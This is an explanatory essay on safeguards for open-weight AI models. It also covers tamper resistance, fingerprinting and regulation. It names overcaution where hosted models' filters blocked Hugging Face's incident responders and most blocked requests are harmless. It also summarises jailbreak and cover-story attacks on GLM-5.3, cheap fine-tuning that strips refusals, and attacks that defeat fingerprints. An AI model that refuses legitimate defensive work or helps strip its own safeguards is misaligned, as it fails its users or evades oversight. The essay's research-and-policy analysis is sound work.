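Keeping a model's weights secret controls who can read them, but it doesn't limit what people can get the model to do. A hospital that runs a locked model in trusted hardware may never see the weights, but the model could still help an employee write malware. A model's behaviour can also be limited without secrecy. For example, an open-weight model may contain too little information about viruses to help anybody make one, even though anyone can read its weights.

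Anyone who has a model's readable weights can change them, and so change how the model behaves. The publisher of an open-weight model therefore needs limits that survive such changes, or at least make them expensive.

### Safeguards that stay on the server

Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as safeguards for its hosted model Claude Fable 5. The classifiers are separate programs that flag harmful requests and can block them. Only safety training changes the model's weights, so it is a model-level safeguard, while the others are system-level. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, makes the same distinction in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

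| Safeguard | On a hosted service | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The company can turn a customer away | The user needs no account |
| Filters | A separate program blocks harmful requests or answers | Absent unless the user installs one |
| Monitoring | The company can spot misuse across many requests | The publisher sees nothing |
| Rate limits | The company can slow a customer down | Only the hardware limits the speed |
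| Forced updates | The company can replace a faulty model for everyone | The old copy keeps working |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | Still present until someone removes them |
| Missing knowledge | The model can't supply what it never learned | Still missing until someone supplies it |

Z.ai screened and monitored requests to GLM-5.3 on its own servers and also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. A downloaded copy keeps only the trained behavior, because the screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers.

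A company that runs an open-weight model for other people can add its own system-level safeguards. For example, a bank could filter and log its employees' requests. That would limit the employees but not the bank, which can switch the filter off.

Local users also have good reason to keep some safeguards, such as resistance to hijacking, which protects them from other people. CAISI tested whether text hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could hijack GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, while it worked as an assistant. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded.

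### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran an 8-bit version on its own cloud servers without adding any filters, much as a local user would. It compared the results with those of American models that had their public safeguards switched on.

In one test, CAISI sent 30 requests for help with hacking to GLM-5.2, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. When it responded to a jailbreak, its answer often contained less relevant detail than its answers without one.

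Another test used ten tasks from ExploitBench. In each, the model receives a flawed version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the patch that fixes the known flaw. It then has to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. CAISI allowed up to 300 messages per task, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

The most likely explanation is that the 30 requests stated a harmful purpose and the exploit tasks didn't. Security testers also build exploits, to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. A model that judges requests by their stated purpose will help these testers, but it will also help an attacker who doesn't state a purpose.

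GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. The biology test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how much they would help someone.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using only prompts, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals, but CAISI did not test a version with its refusals removed.

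### The price of removing GLM-5.3's refusals

Anthropic ran simulated tests on GLM-5.3 in which Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards using three methods. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the researchers ran each version of the test 50 times. A false cover story worked 64% of the time, a second method 92%, and altering the weights every time.

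With 50 runs, 64% means 32 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 76%. The result for altered weights is more certain because all 50 runs succeeded, so the true rate is probably at least 94%.

The comparison with Claude is less informative than it sounds, because only the cover story tested how well Claude itself refuses. Anthropic's API doesn't permit the second method, and customers can't alter Claude's weights because they don't have them. Those two results show the advantage of keeping a model on a server, which GLM-5.3 would also have if Z.ai had never released its weights.

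According to Vonk, removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered version refused 2% to 12%. The altered version's score on science questions did not fall. Audnai's altered version on Hugging Face may be similar. According to Stokel-Walker, Audnai says that version refused 7.5% of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests.

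These refusals were restraining a model capable of hacking. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known V8 flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI found a wider gap on the same benchmark, with GLM-5.3 scoring 61.1% and the best American model 100%, but CAISI gave credit for partial success and counted the best of three attempts. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind closed models.

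Fasano and colleagues say that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", although Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, partly to strengthen the safeguards. Vonk points out that both accounts can be true if the safeguards were removable. Still, "without meaningful safeguards" is a slight overstatement, because a model that refuses nine in ten openly harmful requests will deter some people who download the official version and don't know what else to try.

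### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard by changing the weights. To compare safeguards, researchers need to specify an amount of effort. A safeguard *holds at budget B* if no attacker using B effort can raise the model's harmful performance above a set level.

In symbols, let M be the published model, H(M) its score on a test of harmful abilities, and h the highest score the publisher will accept. Let A(B) be the set of all attacks that someone with budget B could carry out, and a(M) the model that results from attack a. The safeguard holds at B if

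H(a(M)) ≤ h for every a in A(B).

An attacker's budget consists of data, computing and skill, and more of one can partly make up for less of another. Anthropic estimates, for example, that experience would save an attacker about 1,600 GPU-hours on GLM-5.3.

The words "for every" make this a demanding standard, because one successful attack is enough to prove that a safeguard fails at a given budget. Even after a hundred attacks have failed, someone may later find one that works. As with scrambled weights, the publisher can't repair a file that users already have.

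Attackers can also share the cost. If one team spends $4,400 on altering GLM-5.3 and 1,000 people use the result, that is $4.40 per person, and only the team needs to know how to alter models. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. A publisher therefore has to plan for the best-equipped attacker willing to share the result, and the typical user's budget matters much less.

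Unprotected models limit what any of these safeguards can achieve. If a safeguard would cost $1 million to remove, but an equally capable model without it is free, a sensible attacker will download the free model.

A publisher can instead test how dangerous a model would be once someone removed its safeguards. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. Such testing can justify releasing a fairly weak model, but it cannot make a stronger one safe.

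### Training a model to resist changes

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made an early and influential attempt to build such resistance into the weights. Their method, TAR, rehearses attacks during training:

1. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful material, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how much the copy has learned.
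3. Training then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would teach it less.
4. The developer also trains the original on ordinary text so that it keeps its other abilities, and repeats the cycle with different attacks.

The main test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model answered about 71% correctly. After TAR it answered 24% correctly, about what guessing would give. Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the model in 28 ways, for up to 5,000 training steps, and the average score rose only to about 31%. With earlier methods, the average score after attack returned to around 65%.

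The protection lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from about 67% to 55%. That drop is large enough that few users would choose the protected model if they could have the original.

The average also overstates the safeguard's strength, since an attacker will use whichever method works best. If the publisher sets h at 35% and even one of the 28 attacks brings the score to 60%, the safeguard fails, although the average may be only 31%.

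Later tests supported this concern. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and a similar method, and found that small changes to the attacks, or to how the results were measured, could reveal much weaker protection than the original papers had suggested. In some cases, repeating an attack with a different random starting point was enough. Someone who wants to misuse a model can easily try a few dozen variations, so a defence that works only against particular attack settings offers little protection.

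*TamperBench* (2026) addresses this problem with a common set of tests. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, and searches for effective attack settings for each model separately. This compares defences more fairly than letting each team choose its own attacks, but the results apply only to the attacks included.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TAR is meant to suppress dangerous knowledge that a model has already learned. A publisher can also prevent the model from learning it by removing dangerous material from the training data.

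O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. Both filters used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. The stricter filter removed every flagged document. The looser one had a classifier check them first, so that harmless texts containing a suspicious term could stay. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

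The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this resistance was more than ten times better than that of existing defences that developers add after training.

Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the attack, which trains 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens, needs about 1.2 × 10^19 calculations. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed would finish in about nine hours. That would cost less than $20 at the $2 per GPU-hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3.

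The computing budget was therefore tiny, and the result doesn't show what would happen if someone spent $4,400. An attacker would have more trouble finding enough relevant text. At three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens is as much text as 2,500 long books, though a smaller, well-chosen set might work better than a large, carelessly chosen one.

A more recent result suggests that filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to neighbouring subjects. In their largest models, filtering had the same effect on medical ability as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000. Those models were far smaller than GLM-5.3, and medicine may be easier or harder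 to separate from other subjects than weapons are.

The publisher has to filter the data before training, so Z.ai could not apply this method to GLM-5.3 now without training a new model. The existing copies of GLM-5.3 would also remain.

Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A general assistant can do without detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Hacking is harder to filter out, because a model needs largely the same knowledge to exploit a software flaw as to find and fix one. Removing all of that knowledge would probably make the model poor at programming, which is one of the main things people want these models for.

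### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

Filtering training data affects what a language model learns, but not its ability to use information in the prompt. A model that has never read about beekeeping can still answer questions about a beekeeping manual if the user pastes it into the conversation. It can also summarise the manual, compare two chapters or turn the advice into a timetable, because it learned those skills from other subjects.

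O'Brien and colleagues found the same with dangerous knowledge. Their filtered models could use it when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. This attack needs the right document but no training budget.

The researchers also combined filtering with a defence that disrupts the model's internal calculations when a dangerous subject comes up. This helped against attackers who gave the model documents, but those who also fine-tuned it could still overcome the combined defence.

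Publishers can't easily close this gap. A language model is useful because it can read an unfamiliar text and reason about it, and a model that couldn't do this for biology would be little help to a biology student. A hosted service can filter the documents that reach the model, but a publisher can't do this for a local user, who chooses both the documents and the search tool.

Filtering still deters some people, because anyone who supplies the missing knowledge has to know what is missing, find a source and judge whether it is good. A trained biologist could do this, but a novice who hoped the model would explain everything might not manage it. Filtering will deter fewer people as AI agents get better at finding sources themselves, unless search tools block those sources.

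### Defenders who need fewer limits

Limits on a model also affect people with a good reason to do what the limits prevent. After the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face wanted to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

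Hugging Face didn't name the models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, while Fortune (2026) mentions only one unnamed model from a leading American company.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own infrastructure. They used it to work out the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. None of the credentials in the log left Hugging Face's systems during the analysis.

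The company complained that the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". This is hard for any filter that works only from text, because a defender who pastes in a malicious command and asks what it does may send exactly the same message as an attacker who copied the command from somewhere else.

If attacks are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Many of these will come from security workers, whose ordinary requests look most like attacks. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, and acknowledges that this blocks more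 harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a local model ready, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The case is a strong argument for having such a model but a weaker one for removing trained refusals, because Hugging Face doesn't mention having altered GLM-5.2. CAISI's tests suggest that Hugging Face may not have needed to, since the model did security work without refusing when nobody stated a malicious purpose.

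Hosted services could solve part of the problem by checking who their customers are and giving approved security teams a less restricted model. Anthropic already offers its most capable hacking model this way. But a small company may not have approval when an attack starts, and it may not be allowed to send the evidence to an outside server. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes a similar argument for open weights, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

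Others object to the limits on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a program that removes a model's refusals, calls such safeguards "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing them merely turns a model into "an answering machine". But a small number of attackers can do a great deal of damage with a model that is good at hacking, even though most people who use an altered model probably mean no harm.

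There is little public evidence yet of such damage from GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (reported by Blanco, 2026, in a post for the hosting company Donweb). This is some evidence against the more alarming forecasts, but a month is short and attacks are hard to attribute. Hugging Face initially couldn't tell which model had attacked it, and an attacker who runs a model locally leaves no records with a provider.

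Refusals and gaps left by filtering training data both survive a download, but they would have affected Hugging Face's staff differently. If GLM-5.2 had refused to read the log, the staff could have looked for a version without refusals. If Z.ai had filtered hacking out of the training data, the model might not have recognised the attacker's commands, and the staff would have had to teach it during an emergency. Removing detailed knowledge of biological weapons would not have affected their work. This is a reason for publishers to filter out subjects that few legitimate users need, rather than hacking.

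## Tracing copies and enforcing licences and law

A publisher that can't stop people from altering a model may still be able to recognise copies of it. If another company sells the model under a new name, the publisher can then demand that the company follow the licence. Governments also need to know who uses a model before they can enforce most rules about it.

Labels don't help much in tracing copies, because uploaders on Hugging Face can leave out the original model's name. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which spent seven months on a joint study of American companies' use of Chinese models, warned that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Anysphere, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 on a version of Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI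 use* (2026).

### Fingerprints found in the weights

A fingerprint is a natural or planted property of a model that people can use to recognise copies. The weights themselves are a natural fingerprint. A hash of the weights matches only exact copies, so investigators measure how similar two models' weights are.

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two blocks of weights are. It treats each block as a list of numbers, multiplies the matching pairs, adds up the results and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. If a block contains 2, 3 and −1, and fine-tuning changes these to 2.02, 2.97 and −1.01, the similarity is still above 0.9999.

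Two lists of three numbers could look alike by accident, but two large blocks of weights almost never do. The similarity of two random lists of n numbers is typically about 1/√n. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, that is 1/4,096, or 0.00024, so even a similarity of 0.05 would be about 200 times larger than expected by chance. Real weights aren't perfectly random, so a careful investigator would also compare models known to be unrelated.

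Common changes leave this fingerprint largely intact. If quantising adds rounding errors a tenth as large as the weights, the similarity is still about 0.995. Merging, which usually means averaging the weights of two models, has a larger effect. An equal mix of a model and an unrelated one of the same size would have a similarity of about 0.71 to each. Most merges combine models descended from the same original, so the result clearly belongs to that family, but it may be hard to tell which of its models were merged.

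Someone who wants to hide that a model is a copy can reorder its neurons or rescale its weights without changing its answers. Suppose a network has two paths from input to output, one with weights 2 and 3 and the other with weights 5 and 1. Swapping the paths changes the order of the weights, and replacing 2 and 3 with 8 and 0.75 changes their values. Neither change affects the total from multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products, which is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. HuRef, a fingerprinting method from 2023, compares products of this general kind, which stay the same after such changes.

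Weight comparison can't detect distillation, since the new model has weights of its own.

### Fingerprints planted as secret prompts

If a company offers a suspicious model only through an API, outsiders can see its answers but not its weights. A publisher can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint before release:

1. It writes secret prompts that ordinary users would never type, and chooses an unlikely answer to each.
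2. It fine-tunes the model until it gives those answers reliably, and checks that its other abilities haven't suffered.
3. It deposits a hash of the list with someone independent, who records the date.
4. Later, it sends the prompts to the suspicious model and counts the expected answers.

Without the third step, the company could claim that the publisher had tried thousands of odd prompts on its model and written down the responses. The dated hash proves that the list already existed, without revealing the prompts.

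Suppose the publisher uses 20 prompts, and an unrelated model gives the expected answer to each with probability p = 1 in 1,000, independently. The chance of exactly k matches is

C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 20. There are 15,504 ways to choose five, so the chance of exactly five matches is 15,504 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.985, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Six or more matches are so unlikely that including them hardly changes the total.

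The publisher may want to test many models, which makes false matches more likely. The last column below assumes that it tests 3.27 million unrelated models, about as many as Hugging Face hosts.

| Matches required | Chance for one unrelated model | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 in 5,300 | About 610 |
| 3 or more | 1 in 890,000 | About 4 |
| 4 or more | 1 in 210 million | 0.016 |
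| 5 or more | 1 in 65 billion | 0.00005 |

A strict threshold also misses more real copies. If each planted answer has a 50% chance of surviving fine-tuning, a copy has a 99.4% chance of giving at least five of them, but only a 37% chance if each answer's chance of surviving is 20%.

The calculation depends heavily on matches being independent across prompts. If every expected answer were the same word, a faulty model that often repeated that word could match all 20 prompts. The publisher also has to estimate p by testing unrelated models. Running the 20 prompts on 150 models gives 3,000 trials. If none matched, p would probably be below 1 in 1,000, but the evidence is weaker if the models share much of their training data.

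### How well planted fingerprints survive

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), planted 24,576 fingerprints in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without noticeably harming its abilities, and many survived ordinary fine-tuning. A publisher benefits from having thousands because each test reveals some of the secret prompts to the company being tested, which can then block them.

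Merging can weaken a planted fingerprint because averaging dilutes the changes that produce the secret answers. *MergePrint* (2025) simulates a merge during training and strengthens the answers until they survive it. Quantising usually does less damage, since it rounds every weight slightly and doesn't teach the model anything new.

Deliberate attacks are more effective. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues designed attacks that defeated all ten recent schemes they tested while keeping the models useful. For instance, a company that hosts a copy can filter out strange prompts, or avoid the model's most likely first word when its probability is suspiciously high. Fingerprints are therefore less likely to catch a company that tries to hide its copy than one that doesn't.

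If everyone downloads the same file, a fingerprint can identify the model but not the person who leaked it. To trace a leak, a publisher with 50 vetted testers could give each one a version with different secret answers. But two testers who compared their files would see which weights differed and could try to remove both fingerprints.

### Use that nobody can see

Every tracing method needs a copy that the investigator can examine or query. A publisher can test a rival's chatbot or download a suspicious file from a hub, but it has no such access to a model that someone runs at home or inside a company's network.

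Public usage figures also leave out models run on private computers. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But OpenRouter counts only requests that pass through its own service.

The two House committees got most of their information by requesting documents from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash and reviewing the companies' written answers. Airbnb told Reuters that it used a limited number of Chinese models, all through American service providers. Such requests work on large companies with lawyers and reputations, but they would be useless against an anonymous attacker.

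In November 2026, the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make such companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed it. Disclosure would be cheaper than tracing and would reveal some private use, but only by companies that obeyed. A company may also not know that a product it has bought contains a Chinese model.

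### What a licence can do

A model's licence sets the conditions under which other people may use, change and share it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a decades-old software licence that lets anyone use, modify, redistribute and sell the work. The main condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text.

Removing GLM-5.2's refusals and publishing the result therefore doesn't break the licence, provided the notice stays in place. Selling access to the model or using it for hacking doesn't break the licence either, although the hacking may be a crime. A publisher can choose different terms for each release, so users of a later model such as GLM-5.3 have to read that model's licence.

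Other publishers set more conditions for large commercial users. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 adds one condition to the MIT licence. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The House Homeland Security Committee reports that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms are fairly easy to enforce because companies that large are visible and have money to lose.

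### Whether copyright protects weights

Courts have not clearly settled whether copyright protects model weights, and the answer partly determines whom a licence binds. Copyright protects creative work by people. A developer can argue that its staff made creative choices about the data, the architecture and the training. An opponent can argue that nobody chose the weights themselves, which are billions of numbers produced by an automatic process designed to reduce errors. The second argument looks at least as strong as the first in the United States, where courts have insisted on a human author.

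The answer matters most for people who never agreed to the licence. Suppose Ana accepts a publisher's terms on a gated page, downloads the model and gives it to Ben, who has never visited the page. Carla trains a new model on the outputs of Ben's copy.

| Person | If copyright protects the weights | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The publisher can sue for breach of contract and copyright infringement | It can sue only for breach of contract |
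| Ben | It can sue for infringement | It usually has no claim |
| Carla | It has a weak claim, since Carla didn't copy the weights | It usually has no claim |

A gate records Ana's agreement, which helps the publisher against her but not against Ben. Trade secret law doesn't help against Ben either, because the publisher gave up secrecy when it released the weights openly.

Copyright also affects how quickly a publisher can act. Many websites remove material soon after receiving a copyright notice, without waiting for a court. If copyright doesn't protect weights, the publisher has to rely on the hub's rules or get a court order.

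Publishers can discover breaches through fingerprints, careless file names, error messages that mention the original model, or former employees. Once a lawsuit begins, a court can order the defendant to hand over the weights for comparison. The weights are much better evidence than a model's responses to 20 secret prompts, but the publisher needs enough evidence to bring the lawsuit before it can get them.

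### American export controls

American export rules restrict sending certain goods, software and technology abroad, but they generally don't cover information that its owner has published. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added a control, numbered 4E091, on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department left out open-weight models because it judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. A few months later, it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

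One practical reason not to regulate published weights, according to Tech Policy Press, is that nobody can contain their distribution. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an "absence of any U.S. legal tools for regulating published weights" and argues that China deliberately exploits this gap by supporting open weights.

Closed models were easier to restrict than open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the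 order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the department based the order on a power to require licences when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The order was new in treating access to a hosted model as an export. The Harvard Law Review asks whether the provider has "exported" anything, since only prompts and answers cross the border.

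The order took effect at once, whatever the courts would have decided, because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. The same letter to the publisher of an open-weight model could have stopped the publisher from releasing the next version, but it could not have stopped copies already downloaded from running on computers all over the world. It is also unclear how the rules would apply to those copies. The Atlantic Council describes the legal position of a Chinese model file on a server in Frankfurt or Dallas as "unsettled at best".

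A licence requirement could work before publication, but Just Security points out that publishers would have to check who their customers are, "destroying the core of open access". The model would then be gated, and closed to most people, because only approved customers could download it.

### Testing rules and American proposals

The federal testing guidelines of August 2026 exempt American open models. Tech Policy Press published an article against leaving open-weight models out of government risk reviews. According to the article, users can remove safeguards from an open model, but fine-tuning can remove them from closed models too, and that risk is no reason to release a model without safeguards. The article also argues that a review has no force unless the government can ban a model that fails.

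Opponents of a ban usually reply that it can't work. The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted in the article, says that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. The article compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Like gun laws, which stop some buyers, a ban could stop some casual users by keeping a dangerous model off the major hubs and cloud services. But the comparison is imperfect, because police can't reduce the supply of a file by seizing one copy, as they can with a gun, when the remaining copies can be duplicated.

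If an American company's model fails a test while the weights are still on the company's servers, a government ban can stop the release completely. Peng's objection applies to weights that are already public and to foreign publishers.

Congress has shown more interest in promoting open models than in banning them. In September 2026 it advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that businesses in many sectors benefit from their lower costs.

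### Are weights speech?

Any American licensing rule might face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

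Weights are harder to classify. They are somewhat like source code, because researchers share them and learn from studying them. But a person can read source code and follow its reasoning, while nobody can read billions of weights that way. A government could argue that it is regulating what the weights do rather than what they express.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether weights are speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. That seems sensible, because clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court would place little burden on the government and would help the system survive if judges later decided that weights are speech. These protections would also shield publishers from officials who wanted to block a model for political reasons.

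### The European Union's exemptions

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, but excuses them from part of the paperwork for some open models. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The company must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

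The publisher of an exempt model doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Models with "systemic risk" don't get the exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 7 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. The publisher of a model above the threshold has to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

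The European Commission's 2025 guidelines help to show when a publisher's attempts to keep control would cost it the exemption:

- **A gate with automatic approval** probably wouldn't, since the guidelines allow reasonable checks on users that don't discriminate unfairly.
- **Manual approval for a few dozen laboratories** probably would, because the weights wouldn't be public.
- **A licence for research only**, or one that makes large companies negotiate separately, would. People must be free to use the model.
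- **An encrypted file with a key for sale** would, because the publisher charges for access.
- **An encrypted file whose key the publisher later gives to everyone** should qualify from that day.
- **A planted fingerprint** shouldn't matter, since users can still do everything the licence allows.

The judgments about encryption and fingerprints are inferences from the Act's general conditions, which were not written with either in mind. For most publishers, the extra paperwork would matter much less than the control they wanted.

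The Act has less effect on people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals with 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, about a thousand times less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls this a "regulatory blind spot" because the most dangerous changes need very little computing. Other laws may still apply to a product that uses the altered model.

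### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites or apps. Foreigners could still use a model on a Chinese company's servers, but China might stop the company from giving them the weights. The US Commerce Department did almost the reverse in June, when it restricted access to hosted models but not to published weights.

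The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes. Some of GLM-5.3's abilities fit that description fairly well. The controls wouldn't cover technology that is already public, so the model's released weights would be unaffected, but a more capable successor might need permission.

China hasn't turned against open models in general. The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, and the commerce ministry says most AI technologies could still be exported freely. Cheung and Wang had described a similar plan in August, under which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China.

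*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, describes the draft as a potential shift in China's "longtime embrace of open-weight models". Other countries that have built their AI plans on Chinese weights can keep the models they have, since China can't recall them either, but they can't count on getting future ones.

### The case for open weights

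On 24 July 2026, 32 technology companies and organisations published a joint statement, and many more signed later. In Microsoft's copy, the signatories acknowledge that publishers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose prohibition, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. They also argue that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect, whereas a closed model may fail in ways nobody else can detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, they add, one breach or failure could affect a large part of the economy.

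This argument requires only that restricting open models would do more damage than it prevented, so it can hold even if the models do some harm. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from free models, but they would have that interest whether or not the argument is correct.

Gomes also raises a concern about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. A country that can't train its own model can either download one or send its data to a foreign company. If it can no longer download models, Gomes argues, users will turn to unofficial copies and less regulated providers, and governments will see even less of what those users do.

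Some of the evidence for this displacement is weak. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees were breaking workplace rules, probably often with hosted chatbots, so the survey doesn't show how people respond when a government restricts open weights. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. This shows that some chips get past the controls, but the controls may still have kept out far more than got through.

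Gomes proposes making openness safer through hardware that can prove what it is running, with an international body to oversee it. That would require chips most home users don't have, and an owner with physical access can defeat current versions cheaply.

### Anthropic's position

Axios reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the statement. Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

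Anthropic bases its position on two worries. The larger one is that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the model's weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. The other worry is that people might use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open-weight models may carry more of this risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but forbidding American businesses to use them wouldn't help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

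Anthropic therefore supports stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation of American models, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The results would determine whether a particular open model was too dangerous to release.

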